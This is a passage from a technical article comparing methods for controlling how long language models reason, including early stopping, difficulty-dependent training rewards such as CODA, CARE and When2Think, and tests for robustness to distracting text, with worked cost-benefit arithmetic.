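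Published methods differ in how they decide that a model has reasoned enough. DEER and Dynasor-CoT measure the model's certainty, and FlashThink uses a second model to judge. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own, which discourages unnecessary checking instead of forcing a stop. The table gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
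|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, normal | 96.0%; 4,267 | 60.0%; 16,462 |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 94.6%; 3,316 | 50.0%; 11,598 |
| QwQ-32B, FlashThink | 93.2%; 3,144 | 40.0%; 11,861 |
| QwQ-32B, DyCon | 95.8%; 3,345 | 66.7%; 13,640 |
| Qwen3-14B, normal | 95.0%; 4,962 | 70.0%; 16,613 |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 94.0%; 3,316 | 66.7%; 11,135 |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor-CoT | 93.8%; 4,023 | 60.0%; 12,159 |
| Qwen3-14B, DyCon | 95.0%; 3,645 | 70.0%; 14,537 |

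Early stopping saved between a fifth and a third of the tokens in most cases, but reduced accuracy somewhat. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and many of the differences there could be due to chance. Tu and colleagues also had to rebuild FlashThink from its published description.

The marginal-value rule shows when saving tokens justifies losing accuracy. On MATH-500, DEER saved QwQ-32B 951 tokens per problem but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so it is worthwhile if 1,000 tokens are worth more than about 0.015 of a right answer. On AIME 2025, it saved 4,864 tokens per problem but lowered accuracy by 10 points, which raises the break-even value to about 0.021. A user who values 1,000 tokens at less than the break-even value is better off letting the model finish.

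### Discouraging checks on easy steps

DyCon estimates how difficult the problem still is at each step of the trace, whereas Sheng and colleagues' probe predicts length once, before the trace begins. To build DyCon's estimator, Tu and colleagues ran each model on 600 mathematics problems. At every paragraph break, they recorded the model's activations and the number of tokens left in the trace. They took the logarithm of that number, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and fitted a linear formula to predict the result from the activations.

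The estimate *d* then controls words such as "Wait" that often introduce a check. If such a word has a logit that exceeds the average over the vocabulary by *m*, the software lowers it by

$$\delta = (1 - d) \times \begin{cases} m & \text{if } d < \tau, \\ \sqrt{m} & \text{if } d \geq \tau, \end{cases}$$

where *τ* is a fixed threshold. Suppose *m* is 9. On an easy step with *d* = 0.2, below the threshold, the logit falls by 7.2, and the odds of the word shrink by a factor of about 1,300. On a difficult step with *d* = 0.8, above the threshold, it falls by 0.6, and the odds shrink by less than half.

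With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DyCon, which adjusts to difficulty, kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 92.0% and cut the average length from 3,955 tokens to 3,216. When Tu and colleagues instead suppressed the words by the same factor everywhere, accuracy fell to 88.4%. An estimator fitted only on mathematics also worked on other subjects. On GPQA Diamond, it cut the same model's token use by 29% and raised its accuracy from 38.4% to 47.0%.

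The number of tokens left is an imperfect measure of difficulty. If a model habitually rambles on an easy problem, it will have many tokens left, so the estimator will rate the problem as difficult and suppress less. A distractor that lengthens the trace could have the same effect. Tu and colleagues warn that the estimate may be unreliable on unusual or adversarial inputs and could end the reasoning too soon.

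DyCon's introduction describes raising the logits of checking words on difficult steps, but the formula above can only lower them. In this form, DyCon can remove unnecessary checks but not add missing ones.

### Several short traces instead of a long one

Parallel sampling is another way to spend extra tokens without retraining the model. *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that stretching R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on GSM8K from 385 tokens to about 16,000 made the model less accurate. Spending the same 16,000 tokens on parallel traces raised accuracy by 10.1% compared with normal reasoning.

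The stretched trace is a weak baseline because the software repeatedly forced the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped. A model trained to use long traces might do better with one. The study also didn't test any model larger than 8 billion parameters. Even so, parallel traces have an advantage, because each one can end where the model would normally end it.

Winning that comparison doesn't mean that 16,000 tokens were well spent. If each 1,000 tokens must add 0.05 of a right answer to be worthwhile, the extra tokens would need to add about 0.78 right answers, but they would add only about 0.10. The first few traces usually provide most of the benefit. Suppose each trace takes 400 tokens and is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and all wrong traces give the same answer.

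| Number of traces | Majority vote right | Gain from the last step | Cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | | |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.084 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.053 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.037 | 0.04 |

Here the developer should stop at five. The vote still fails if a strong distractor misleads most of the traces. One possible fix is to vary the prompt between traces, for example by filtering the documents for some traces and leaving them in full for others. The traces would then be less likely to make the same mistake.

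### A reward that depends on difficulty

The methods so far leave the model's weights alone. CODA instead trains the model with GRPO, using its own success rate as the measure of difficulty. The model attempts each question 16 times, and *s* is the share of right answers. Two gates then determine whether length raises or lowers the reward:

$$w_{\text{easy}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - 0.75}{0.25}\right), \qquad w_{\text{hard}} = \max\left(0, \frac{0.25 - s}{0.25}\right).$$

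A right answer earns

$$r = 1 + 0.2\,(w_{\text{hard}} - w_{\text{easy}})\,\sigma(z),$$

and a wrong answer earns 0. Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average attempt at that question, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1. The table shows the reward for a right answer one standard deviation shorter or longer than average.

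| Right attempts out of 16 | Shorter right answer | Longer right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.946 | 0.854 |
| 14 | 0.973 | 0.927 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.027 | 1.073 |

Training therefore favours short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones. If every attempt at a question is wrong, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

Wu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on 40,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model after ordinary GRPO and after CODA.

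| Benchmark | GRPO: accuracy, tokens | CODA: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 92.9%; 812 | 92.9%; 203 |
| GSM8K | 92.5%; 825 | 92.5%; 311 |
| MATH | 87.8%; 2,270 | 87.6%; 1,700 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.1%; 7,389 | 22.9%; 7,275 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 65.5%; 3,546 | 65.6%; 2,982 |

CODA removed most of the tokens on easy problems without lowering accuracy. A plain length penalty used fewer tokens on average (2,773, against 2,982 for CODA), but accuracy fell to 64.4%. On the AIME problems, CODA used about as many tokens as GRPO, so its main effect was to cut tokens on easy problems rather than add them on hard ones.

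The results of training depend on how the reward treats length. When Wu and colleagues doubled the penalty for long answers to easy questions, the model got fewer training questions right. When they also gave the length bonus to wrong answers on hard questions, responses grew much longer but no more accurate.

CODA's gates are based on the idea that harder questions gain at least as much from extra tokens as easier ones. Results from He and colleagues suggest otherwise, because length mattered mainly on questions answered correctly in 25% to 75% of attempts, where both gates are zero.

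### Rewarding the length that works

He and colleagues designed a reward for these partly solvable questions, called Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE). It sorts the attempts at a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer of length *L* earns

$$r = y + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}},$$

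where *d* is −1 if the shorter half did better, +1 if the longer half did better and 0 if they tied. If three of the four shortest attempts are right but only one of the four longest, *d* is −1 and training favours shorter answers. Questions that the model always or never solves have no length term.

He and colleagues designed CARE to address problems with simpler length rewards. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers on every question, its responses got shorter at first but later grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. When they rewarded long answers, later growth in length tended to come with more repetition. CARE raised accuracy on HMMT 2026, a mathematics competition, by up to 4 points over GRPO. It also cut Qwen3-4B's average token use by up to 37%, though this is relative to the untrained model rather than GRPO.

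The comparison between halves is noisy. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on each of eight attempts, whatever their length. The two halves will still differ in accuracy 73% of the time, and CARE will then reward or penalize length for no reason. Over many questions these errors partly cancel, but they make training less stable. An early mistake can also make wrong attempts long. In that case *d* is −1, even though writing less would not have prevented the mistake.

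CARE's length term also applies to wrong answers, which is a further risk. When *d* is +1, a wrong answer at the maximum length gets a reward of 1, as much as a right answer of almost no length. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding length in wrong answers made their model write more without solving more. Multiplying the length term by *y* would remove that incentive while keeping CARE's focus on partly solvable questions.

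### Choosing no, short or long thinking

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using competition problems from MATH, to choose how much to reason. The model makes this choice with its first token: NoThink, Short or Long. The first token is a natural place for the choice because even an ordinary first word can strongly affect length.

A correct answer in NoThink mode starts with a reward of 1.3, which falls with every token. In Short mode the reward starts at 1.2 and falls more slowly, and in Long mode it is always 1. The reward is therefore highest in NoThink mode up to about 800 tokens, in Short mode from there to 3,000, and in Long mode after that. During training, an answer also counts as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode. Without these caps, the model could choose Short mode and then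 reason at length.

The main danger is that the model ends up always choosing the same mode. A mode with a slight advantage gets chosen more often, so training strengthens it further. Kassenaar and colleagues counter this by adding

$$\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - f\right)$$

to an attempt's advantage, where *f* is the share of attempts that chose the same mode. This encourages rare modes and discourages common ones. They apply the encouragement only to right answers and the discouragement only to wrong ones, so the model never gains from being wrong in an unusual mode. In the first part of training they also force some attempts into each mode, because the original model never produces the mode tokens by itself.

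After training, the model chose NoThink for about 20% of attempts, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. It used the two shorter modes mostly on problems that people had rated as easy. On MATH-500, the average response fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. That trade is worthwhile if saving 1,000 tokens per problem matters more than losing about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The savings were larger on GSM8K (76%) and smaller on the difficult AIME problems (12%).

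An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens did not solve the remaining puzzles. Because no problems required the long mode, the model could not learn when to use it and settled on one mode within 50 training steps. A developer should therefore check that some training questions need long reasoning and others don't. The successful results also come from a single small model trained only on mathematics.

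### When2Think

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, combine a choice between thinking and not thinking with control over the length of the trace. Before each pass through the training data, a reference model attempts every question 16 times. Its success rate *p* and average length *τ* then set the reward for a right answer of length *T*:

$$r = 1 + 0.05\,\exp\left(-\frac{0.9\,p\,T}{\tau}\right) - 0.9\,p.$$

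If the model skips its trace, the exponential term is replaced by 1, and a wrong answer earns −0.9*p*. A tiny constant prevents division by zero but otherwise has no practical effect.

| Right answer | Reference model always right | Reference model right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.825 |
| Half the reference length | 0.132 | 0.820 |
| Twice the reference length | 0.108 | 0.807 |

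Short answers always earn slightly more, but the difference is smaller on hard questions. A right answer to a hard question also earns much more than a right answer to an easy one. Because training compares rewards across questions as well as between attempts at the same question, this higher reward can reinforce a long trace that solves a hard problem.

On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score rose from 46.0% to 56.0% after this training, and its average length fell from 14,195 tokens to 10,236. The score is pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts is right. DeepScaleR-Preview, a reasoning model trained on the same dataset with a different method, scored 58.0% with 8,473 tokens. Most of the improvement on these problems may therefore come from further math training rather than from When2Think's way of allocating tokens.

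### Leaving out questions that cost too much

When several questions share a budget, the best allocation may skip some. None of the training methods above teaches this, because they give each question its own budget. In the exams by Fan and colleagues, models mostly worked through the questions in order and barely adjusted for how many points each was worth.

Suppose 6,000 tokens remain for three questions worth 10 points each.

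| Question | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected points | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 50% | 5 | 1.25 |
| B | 2,000 | 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
| C | 3,000 | 80% | 8 | 2.7 |

Answering A and B in order uses the whole budget for an expected 14 points. Skipping A and answering B and C yields 17 points and leaves 1,000 tokens. Under a shared budget, tokens used on one question can't earn points on another, so the model should apply the same minimum gain per token to every question. A hard question should get more tokens only if they would add more points there than elsewhere.

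A developer could train for this by giving the model whole exams, having it write "solve" or "skip" before each question, and rewarding the total points scored before the cutoff. The model could learn to always make the same choice, as it can with thinking modes, so the exams should contain both questions worth solving and questions worth skipping. A single reward for the whole exam also gives the same credit to a wise skip and a wasteful attempt. Scoring the same exam again with one decision reversed would show how that decision affected the total.

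### Whether better allocation reduces distraction

The tests of CODA, CARE, DyCon and three-mode training used questions without added distractors. When2Think comes closest to a distractor test. Shim and colleagues used about 9,000 problems from GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by adding distractors, rewording them, or changing their numbers or structure. After training, the model wrote 1,052 tokens per problem instead of 590, and its pass@3 score rose from 79.4% to 85.7%. If 1,000 extra tokens are worthwhile when they raise the score by at least 5 percentage points, the extra 462 tokens needed to raise it by 2.3 points. They were worthwhile by that standard, since the score rose by 6.3 points.

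This result suggests that a method for saving tokens can also use more of them where they help. It is weaker evidence about distraction, because the score combines all the kinds of alteration. The benchmarks don't include the original GSM8K problems, so we can't tell whether the gap between clean and altered problems shrank or the model became better at arithmetic. Pass@3 can also hide distraction, as on NoisyBench. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which has no reasoning trace, scored 84.3% with 360 tokens.

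Shorter traces should help when a model finds the right answer and later abandons it. Claude Opus 4 did this with the board game and the video game. Stopping it early might have preserved the right answer, and suppressing "Wait" might have made it return to the distractor less often.

But "Wait" can also introduce a correction, as it does in the invented trace about the apple and the orange. The effect of stopping early is

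$$\Delta = P(\text{right at the stop, wrong at the end}) - P(\text{wrong at the stop, right at the end}).$$

An experimenter can record a trial answer at the proposed stopping point, then let the trace continue to see whether further reasoning changes it. Suppose that on prompts with distractors, further reasoning turns a correct answer wrong 12% of the time and a wrong answer correct 7% of the time, while on clean prompts the rates are 2% and 9%. Stopping early would then raise accuracy by 5 percentage points on prompts with distractors and lower it by 7 on clean ones. If one prompt in ten has a distractor, overall accuracy would fall by 5.8 points.

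Stopping early does not correct the answer when a distractor misleads the model from the start. A model that mistakes a simple question for the birthday paradox may give the same wrong trial answer each time, so the answer looks settled. The developer then has to remove the distractor or train the model to recognise the relevant text, for example with the Rationale-Aware Reward.

If irrelevant text suppresses checking, as Shakespeare's plays did for Qwen3-32B, shortening the trace may make the problem worse. DyCon's estimator might rate a step as easy because the model is more confident, and so suppress the remaining checks. Nobody seems to have tested this. A developer could do so by comparing DyCon's estimates for the same partial trace with and without the plays in the prompt.

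Distractors can also distort the difficulty estimates used in training. If a distractor lowers a model's success rate on an easy question to 20%, CODA treats the question as hard and gives longer correct answers a bonus. The bonus is at most 4% of the reward, so if short attempts are correct more often, training will probably still favour them. CARE would respond to that difference more directly, by comparing the two halves and penalizing length. CARE is therefore the most promising of these methods for distractors that do more harm in longer traces, provided the training data include questions with such distractors.

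### An acceptance test

Before using one of these methods, a developer should test the model with and without it, on clean prompts and on prompts with distractors, at several requested budgets. The figures below are invented to show what a successful repair would look like.

| Requested budget | Clean: before, after | Distractor: before, after | Gap: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 70%, 70% | 68%, 68% | 2, 2 |
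| 1,000 tokens | 82%, 82% | 78%, 79% | 4, 3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 90%, 89% | 76%, 85% | 14, 4 |
| 16,000 tokens | 92%, 91% | 70%, 84% | 22, 7 |

The repair makes the model less distractible at the same length, but lowers its accuracy on clean prompts by about 1 point. A method that only shortens traces would leave every figure in the table unchanged. But if it cut the model's usual trace from 4,000 tokens to 1,000, accuracy with distractors would still rise from 76% to 78%, while clean accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%. An experimenter who tested only prompts with distractors, and only at the model's natural length, would mistake this for a repair.

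The experimenter should record how many tokens the model actually uses as well as the budget requested. With an open-weight model, budget forcing can keep the reasoning for the two versions to similar lengths. The model should also answer every prompt once without a requested budget, since people will normally use it that way. Some questions should include an unusual detail that matters. For factual questions, the experimenter should count false answers and declined answers separately.

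The developer should decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy on clean questions is acceptable, because detecting a small drop takes many questions. If the repair changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is about ±3.1 percentage points with 400 questions and ±1.4 with 2,000. Testing 2,000 questions with and without the irrelevant information, at four budgets, before and after the repair, takes 32,000 answers. A smaller first round can rule out methods that clearly fail.

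We can then use the same results to choose the token budget. Suppose each additional 1,000 tokens must raise accuracy by at least 0.01 to be worth using. Before the repair, going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens helps on clean prompts but hurts on prompts with distractors. After the repair, the same increase raises accuracy by 0.07 on clean prompts and 0.06 on prompts with distractors. Both gains exceed the required 0.03, so 4,000 tokens is the better budget for both. Going from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens would require a further gain of 0.12, but accuracy would rise by at most 0.02.
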